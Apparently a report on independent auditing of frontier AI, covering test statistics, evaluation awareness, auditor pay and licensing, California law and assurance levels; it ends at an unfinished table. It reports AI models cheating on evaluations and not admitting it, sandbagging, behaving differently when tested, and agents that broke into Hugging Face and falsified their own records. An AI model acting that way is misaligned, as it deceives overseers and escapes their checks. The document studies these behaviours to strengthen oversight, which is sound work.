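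Auditors need transcripts because scores can mislead. The AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models looked up answers online, probed the evaluation software and attacked systems that had nothing to do with the task. The institute asked them about it afterwards, and less than half the time they named what they had done and called it wrong. An auditor who saw only the score might credit a model with hacking skill when it had looked up the answer.

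### How much a clean result proves

The choice of 300 trials comes from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the safeguard fails on any one request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Therefore, 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. A rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures in every million requests.

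A pass mark of zero failures can fail good safeguards. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed 1% limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the developer would then need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to support "below 1%". The standard should specify in advance whether a developer may extend the test after a failure.

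The record has to include earlier runs, because otherwise developers will be tempted to start again after a failure. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. But a developer that runs the whole test ten times and reports only the best run has about a 40% chance of reporting no failures.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 requests and runs each of them ten times. If the model always treats the same request the same way, the developer has 30 independent results, not 300, and the upper bound is almost 10%. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent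 ones, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. The auditor has to estimate the correlation from other tests, because every result in a clean run is the same.

Even 300 different requests may cover too narrow a range. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An auditor who draws the requests at random from a large pool can generalise the results to that pool but not beyond it.

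Tuning also uses up questions. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions to improve prompts and settings and keeping the other 20–30% for the final result. An evaluator who began with 300 questions would have 60 to 90 left, which would support a bound no tighter than 5% to 3.3%. Getting 300 final trials would take 1,000 to 1,500 questions, although the guidance allows a smaller tuning share when the set is large.

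The result is even weaker evidence against attackers, because they don't draw requests at random. Against a safeguard that fails 0.5% of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker does better by learning from each refusal. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it and share it online. That wording might succeed nearly every time, even though the average failure rate across the pool stays below 1%.

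A standard for safeguards should therefore also require a search by experts. It could give five specialists 200 hours each to try to break the safeguards, and require the developer to report how long the first success took and whether the same method worked on other requests. The 3/n formula doesn't apply to such a search. If the specialists find nothing, the auditor can conclude that the safeguards withstood that much effort from people of that skill.

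### Models that suspect a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Developers and testers often have one AI agent review another agent's actions and the reasoning text the second agent uses to plan them. A model may also write in its reasoning text that it suspects it is being tested.

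Models sometimes behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

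OpenAI researchers compared six models' results on a safety test, which measured whether models respect warnings, with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they more often recognised that they were being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

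The researchers think the models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The match between test cases and real cases was approximate, and six models is a small sample. Still, the finding means that a standards body cannot allow for test awareness by adding a safety margin to every pass mark, because the error can go in either direction.

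In tests of dangerous abilities, a model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that a model could do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Sandbagging would also undermine the trial count, because if a model recognises all 300 tasks as parts of one test and holds back on each, the 300 results have a single cause and are weak evidence of what happens outside the test.

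The International Network recommends reporting any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and discussing how it might affect the results. It would be a mistake to also fail models that mention the test too often, because a developer could pass by training its model to stop mentioning tests. That would hide the problem without fixing it. There are already signs that such evidence is disappearing. The non-profit lab Transluce found that models adapt their behaviour slightly to who they think the user is. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't.

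A better requirement is to compare test results with a sample of real use, as OpenAI did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't let auditors anticipate new problems. He is right about rare disasters, which will almost never appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. But the samples can show how far behaviour in an artificial test differs from real behaviour in common situations, and auditors currently have few other ways to find this out.

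### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful when models get too good at it, or when its questions end up in training data. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated network that OpenAI's models broke into. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times. The result still showed that the model had reached a worrying level, but the test can no longer show how much further the next model has gone. If a standard had made it the official measure of cyber ability, the standards body would already need to replace it.

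Keeping test questions secret helps stop developers from training models on them. In July 2026 NIST began testing models on data that it withholds from developers for this reason, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. The approach would also suit tests of dangerous abilities, but it does not keep tests from becoming too easy as models improve.

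A standard will last longer if it describes the kind of test a developer must use rather than naming a specific one. It could require tasks that the developer has never seen, that represent a stated threat, and that the previous generation of models mostly failed. When models begin to pass most of the tasks in a set, the auditor would move to a harder set without waiting for a new edition of the standard. This gives auditors more discretion, so two auditors may choose tests of different difficulty. A shared pool of tasks, managed by a body other than the developers, would reduce that problem.

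### Provisional standards

ISO usually gives a committee up to three years to write a standard and reviews it on a five-year cycle, which is slow compared with the pace of new models. When ISO/IEC 42001 came out, GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable family of models. The company has since reached GPT-6.2 Astra, and the standard's first scheduled review may not come until 2028. Less formal guidance is faster but still too slow. Comments on CAISI's benchmark guide closed at the end of March 2026, and in July the International Network was still citing the initial draft. Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute calls the progress in models' cyber abilities since April "striking".

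Some opponents of early standards conclude that nobody should set fixed rules yet. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made this case against California's SB 813 in August. It argued that auditing methods are still developing, that they vary with the system and the risk, and that a state scheme could favour particular methods too early. By then, legislators had removed the bill's two tiers of state-written standards, and the group welcomed the removal. It would rather rely on the international committees, which have published more than 20 AI standards, and on companies' own impact assessments.

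This argument is strong against fixed pass marks. If a standards body set the pass mark at 1% this year on little evidence, insurers and courts might treat the number as settled long after attackers had found a way round safeguards that met it. A developer could also stop improving its safeguards once it had passed. And a premature choice of test could steer research towards whatever is easiest to score.

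The argument is much weaker against rules on records and methods. A developer should keep its transcripts, disclose repeated runs and test the version it sells, whatever tests turn out to be best. Developers are already releasing models on the basis of their own tests, so waiting for a shared standard leaves each of them to set its own rules. Impact assessments don't change this, because the company assesses itself. Delay also slows the science that the critics want to wait for, since auditors can't learn which methods predict real failures if every developer reports something different.

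The better course is to publish provisional standards and revise their parts at different speeds. Requirements for responsibilities and record-keeping could go through ISO and stay in place for years. A smaller technical body could update the evaluation methods annually. Task sets and pass marks could sit in a separate annex that expires, perhaps after six months, so that a pass mark lapses unless someone justifies it again with new evidence.

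Frequent revision forces auditors to retrain, makes it hard for small developers to keep up, and gives large ones a new chance to lobby for a looser limit every six months. A developer might also rush a release to avoid a stricter edition. To limit these problems, the edition in force on the release date should apply, with a short grace period for tests already under way, and every audit report should name the edition the auditor used. Customers could then find out which test a model passed and whether the standards body still endorses it.

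## Qualifying and paying the auditors

If a standard leaves auditors to choose harder tests as models improve, an incompetent auditor might choose a test that a dangerous model can pass, and one who wants next year's contract might do so on purpose. A scheme therefore needs a way to decide who may audit and a way to pay auditors that does not reward leniency.

### What an auditor has to prove

Auditors need a wide range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology that call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and for examining the incentives inside the company. Few organisations employ all these people. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the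 field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

An accreditor could set applicants a practical exam. Laboratories in other industries already take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the examiner knows. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, so it may have failed more from lack of access than from lack of skill. An accreditor would have to give applicants the access they would have in a real audit.

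Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. An audit scheme therefore can't require auditors to have no ties at all, and has to decide which ties they must disclose and which disqualify them. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded assessors, who get employee-like access. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a negative finding about Claude could also hurt Accenture's sales. The two companies didn't address this in their press releases.

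Auditors also need good security, because they may hold working attacks, secret test questions and passwords to a developer's systems. A small non-profit might be easier for a spy to break into than Google. Lastly, auditors must be accountable for bad work, so someone has to be able to re-examine old audits, hear complaints and bar auditors from doing more.

For now, developers mostly apply these tests themselves when they choose whom to hire. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about conflicts of interest. The answers help readers, but nobody uses them to reject evaluators. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would qualify auditors, but it has not launched. California has gone furthest toward qualifying auditors, with AB 1405 and SB 813.

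### California's compulsory registry

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with theirs. A test of how well a model can hack probably wouldn't count unless state law required the developer to run it. Much of what frontier evaluators do today may therefore fall outside the registry.

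To register, an auditor gives the Government Operations Agency its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claims about accuracy. Auditors don't have to pass an exam. They must assign people who together have the necessary skills, but the law provides for an investigation only after somebody reports a violation. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

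The conflict rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- An auditor may not assess its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.
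- An audit firm may not assign someone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The last rule allows an engineer who left a developer 13 months ago to audit their old team. If the engineer still owns shares in the developer, only the general rule on financial ties could prevent the audit. The law restricts auditors who want to join a developer even less. An earlier draft barred them from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but under the enacted law the ban ends with the audit, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the company days after signing a favourable report.

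Each report must set out the audit's scope and objectives, its results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and the auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law. The report must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access, which may be the most useful part. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, long enough for an investigator to reconstruct most disputed audits.

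Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Relying on the profession's rules makes more sense for independence than for expertise, because accountants have detailed rules about conflicts of interest, but knowing how to check a payroll system doesn't help much in judging a test of bioweapons knowledge.

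The agency can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that running the registry under an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors split that cost through fees, each would pay $100,000–200,000 a year, which would be hard on a small non-profit. The fee would be much lower if hundreds of firms that audit ordinary business software also registered.

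### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates the voluntary tier, in which an auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) and the agency decides whether it qualifies. This is closer to accreditation, because the agency judges the auditor's competence in advance. As enacted, SB 813 requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control.

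The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation. These have to cover conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. AB 1405 does not cover the last of these. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence.

The law requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what a competent audit would involve, but they would also be helping to choose their employers' auditors. BSA, the software trade group, is concerned that a designation specific to one state could diverge from international standards. The law partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to let companies reuse audits that meet substantially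 similar requirements.

Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved two of the deadlines in these laws:

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the criteria and application process for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

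The legal site Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the registry. December is correct, because the order's May deadline applies only to the part of the law on IVOs. Registration will be optional for the following 13 months. AB 1405's conflict rules apply to registered auditors, so a firm that registers early will accept restrictions that unregistered competitors can avoid until 2029.

### When the client pays

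SB 813 lets a developer pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO can still hope to be hired again, which is the bigger problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

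Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate the securities' safety. The US government officially recognised the main agencies, and many investors chose or were required to rely on their ratings. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of them were eventually downgraded.

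*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share against Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' corporate bond ratings went up and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that IVOs would also check the legal minimum and compete on speed and price, because a stricter firm would lose clients. He thinks AI may be a harder case than buildings. A building's buyer wants the fire code enforced, but some buyers of AI would be happy with a lenient audit, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

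Punishment would have to be severe to change this. Suppose a developer's contract brings an auditor $2 million a year in profit, and honestly reporting bad results carries a 50% chance of losing the next five years' work. Honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable. If the chance is 90%, about $5.6 million is enough. These numbers are invented and leave out conscience and reputation. But Scholl reports that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined $745,000, which in this example wouldn't deter even an auditor who was certain to be caught.

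The risk of losing their reputation sometimes disciplines auditors when fines don't. Arthur Andersen's clients left after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts the firm had audited. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Supporters of IVOs believe that the government can control the competition for clients. In the version that Freedman promotes, the government sets the standards and licenses the auditors, who can lose their licences if they fail to deliver the required outcomes. Private firms would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and the technical findings would stay separate from political decisions. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, stresses that the law will require IVOs to have expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

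The threat of losing a licence is a limited deterrent, because serious AI disasters should be rare and a lenient auditor could go years without a visible failure, as the rating agencies did. The enacted law also doesn't set any outcomes for IVOs to achieve, so the agency would have to notice poor work in some other way. Supporters can fairly point out that developers in California gain less from a lenient audit than Scholl assumes. He criticises a plan that would partly shield developers from liability, whereas under SB 813 an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. If the legal benefits grew, developers would be more tempted to shop for a lenient IVO.

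### Donors, investors, insurers and governments

METR, the best-known evaluator, is a non-profit that tests what models can do on their own. It said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free access to models and the computing power to run them. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together to fund large projects. AVERI does accept donations from developers' employees. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026.

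Refusing payment helps, but METR still needs the developers, who can punish a non-profit by not inviting it back. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free use of models and work on unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep the labs willing to work with them.

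Donors also have their own views. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, grew with funding from effective altruism. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, and many of its donors worry about AI causing human extinction. He also finds the same people in several organisations. For example, Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators over their links to the movement.

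These ties don't show that anybody has changed a result. If anything, donors who fear AI should want evaluators to be tough on developers. The more plausible risk is that evaluators study the dangers their donors care about, such as models escaping human control, and neglect others, such as biased loan decisions. A panel of evaluators with different funders would reduce this risk.

For-profit evaluators can grow faster. Irregular, a security company that tests models for leading developers, announced $80 million in investment in September 2025, more than four times METR's grant. Large consultancies such as Accenture can put still more people on a project. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that the field needs a viable business model. But investors expect growth, and with only a few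 frontier developers to sell to, the easiest way to grow is to sell each of them more services, which makes evaluators more reluctant to offend any client.

Insurers have a better reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when an auditor misses a danger. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the testing laboratory that became UL. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Dattani co-founded, raised $15 million in 2025 to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. But a policy's limit caps the insurer's loss. If a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an attack does $50 million of damage or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two.

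Governments can pay for evaluations without needing repeat business from developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can do demanding technical work. But public evaluators depend on politicians, and a government that wants its country's companies to win the AI race may not welcome a finding that holds one of them back. It may also struggle to match private-sector salaries.

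### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting factories to have outside audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report an experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 factories to a different system for two years, and left the rest under the existing one.

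In the new system, factories could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, higher than the usual price. Independent engineers also made back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The rules had changed their behaviour, so choosing auditors of good character would not have been enough.

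The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), with most of the fall at the dirtiest sites. The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. A scheme that copied only the central fund, for example, might get a much smaller benefit.

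### Assigning auditors to a handful of developers

Perhaps half a dozen companies develop frontier AI, and only a few organisations can test for any particular danger. If four firms are qualified to assess biological risks, random assignment will amount to a rotation, and every firm will audit the same developer again within a few years. A rotation would still stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with the next contract. The scheme would also have to ban auditors from selling other services to the developers, or a developer could reward leniency with consulting work.

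The small market makes back-checks easier. Six developers with four audits each would make 24 audits a year, few enough for a second team to repeat the most important measurements in all of them. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model for the second team to test. But no instrument can check a judgement such as "these safeguards are adequate", and two good teams might honestly disagree about it. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore depend only on measurements, because otherwise auditors will start guessing what the second team will say.

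Unlike Gujarat's factories, developers in a voluntary scheme can refuse to let the auditor in. One compromise would be to let a developer reject one assigned auditor a year and make it publish the reason. The factories also had a regulator to fear. Without one, honest reports on AI models will change little unless customers, insurers, courts or officials act on them.

Auditors could be paid from a common pool. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay into one so that developers no longer pay their evaluators directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Contributors would have to commit for several years at a time, as they would for a standards body's budget.

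California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for compulsory independent oversight of AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not law, and legislators cannot take them up until they return on 7 December. CalMatters reports that the state would license IVOs and consider assigning them to developers itself. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four expert advisers, developed an early version of the IVO idea with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

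The recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would tax only the companies that agree to them. If the state wants the money before it makes audits compulsory, it should charge every large developer, whether or not it has been audited.

Assignment has failed politically before. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign rating work to the credit agencies, but Congress reduced this to a study in the final law, and regulators never introduced assignment. Scholl also objects in principle that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs innovate. That would happen only if every auditor got an equal share of the work. The body running the scheme could make auditors compete on accuracy by giving more audits to firms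 whose results hold up under back-checks.

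## Carrying out an audit

Once a scheme has assigned an auditor, the auditor and the developer agree on the audit's scope, the claims it will test and what the auditor may see. The auditor then runs tests, interviews staff, writes up the findings, hears the developer's reply, publishes a report and later checks what has changed. An audit can go wrong at any of these steps without readers of the report noticing.

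One recent investigation shows in unusual detail most of the choices an auditor faces, although it examined an incident rather than compliance with a standard. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR soon called on developers to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and the two agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

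### Scope

An audit can cover one model or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue for the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the developer's best-behaved model and never sees a riskier one that only staff or selected customers use.
- The developer changes the system after the test, for example by loosening a filter or adding a tool.
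- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat might still help when software divides the work into many small steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief could copy the model and run it without any safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Auditors might find an undisclosed training run in records of how a company uses its chips, or learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a check before release.

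The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed that model.

Auditing a whole company costs more than auditing part of it, and a small team that tries may examine everything badly. A narrower audit can still be useful if the report states what it left out and why. Readers have reason to be suspicious when the developer set the scope and there were problems just outside it. OpenAI chose the dates that METR would investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR could examine neither. The agreed questions also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training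 and whether the planned fixes were adequate. METR disclosed all of these limits, so readers at least know what the investigation did not cover.

### Claims and assurance levels

The auditor next has to decide which claims to test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is investigating at OpenAI. One is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining human control. This is a good question to ask because OpenAI could clearly do badly on it.

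Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. If the criteria change later without a good reason, or the auditor uses only tests that the developer picked, the auditor is probably just confirming what the developer already believed.

How firmly the auditor can answer depends on the time and access available. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe four steps:

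| Level | Time and access | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; tests several versions of a model from outside, with some safeguards switched off, and reads selected documents | The developer's statements are largely true | There are no glaring problems in the system examined |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sees some of the model's internals, safety documents, logs and decision records, and interviews staff in several teams | The samples are representative and the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The developer's test results hold up, and it followed its own rules in the areas examined |
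| AAL-3, high | Several years; has full access to all models and can examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There is very probably no major hidden training run or serious misstatement |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several teams use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer may be trying hard to cheat | The developer is complying, even allowing for determined deception |

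To check the earlier claim that a developer's safeguards stop users from getting serious help with a cyberattack, an auditor at AAL-1 might spend three weeks sending the model requests from a private test set, with the safeguards on and then off. The auditor would also read an overview of the safeguards and interview a few key people. If none of this revealed a problem, the auditor could write: "In three weeks of testing, we found no way to get working help with a cyberattack from the version we received." The auditor would be taking the developer's word that customers use the same version. A more skilled attacker might still succeed, and the developer might have given one large customer a version with weaker safeguards.

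At AAL-2, the auditor would have months to check some of those assumptions. The auditor could rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, remove each safeguard in turn to see what it contributes, and look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Statistical comparisons of outputs could show whether customers use the model that the auditor tested. Release checklists and interviews would show whether anyone overruled the safety team. The auditor could then write: "We reproduced the developer's results, customers use the version we tested, and the developer followed its release rules." But if the developer had hidden the large customer's version, the auditor could still miss it.

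Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

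At the end of 2025, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Practice has since moved towards AAL-2 in places. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But one audit can meet different levels in different respects. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR read the unedited reasoning of more than a thousand agents and question the researchers studying them. Yet METR couldn't send a single prompt to the main model involved, which even an AAL-1 auditor would expect to do, and it had days instead of weeks. An auditor should therefore report access, time and assumptions separately, because a single number would hide these differences.

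### Access

It matters who selects the evidence, because the developer knows where the embarrassing records are. METR began with about 80 agent transcripts, which record what each agent did and thought, and part of the message board the agents used to coordinate. It asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and the full board. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR still didn't know what was missing.

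On its second visit, METR found a way to estimate how much of the relevant activity it had. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

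METR drew another 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them, at least tentatively, to agents in the larger set. This supports the claim that less than about 5% of the messages came from agents outside the set. Other auditors could use this method when they have a full list of something, such as releases or security alerts, and want to check whether the detailed records they have received are complete.

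The extra transcripts changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the report would have relied on those records without mentioning the falsification.

When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Some refusals are reasonable, since auditors could leak trade secrets or customers' data. Auditors can often address this risk by using the developer's own computers on its premises, but the developer should not be able to watch the tests.

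### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to host embedded assessors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out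 narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.) Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish.

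| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
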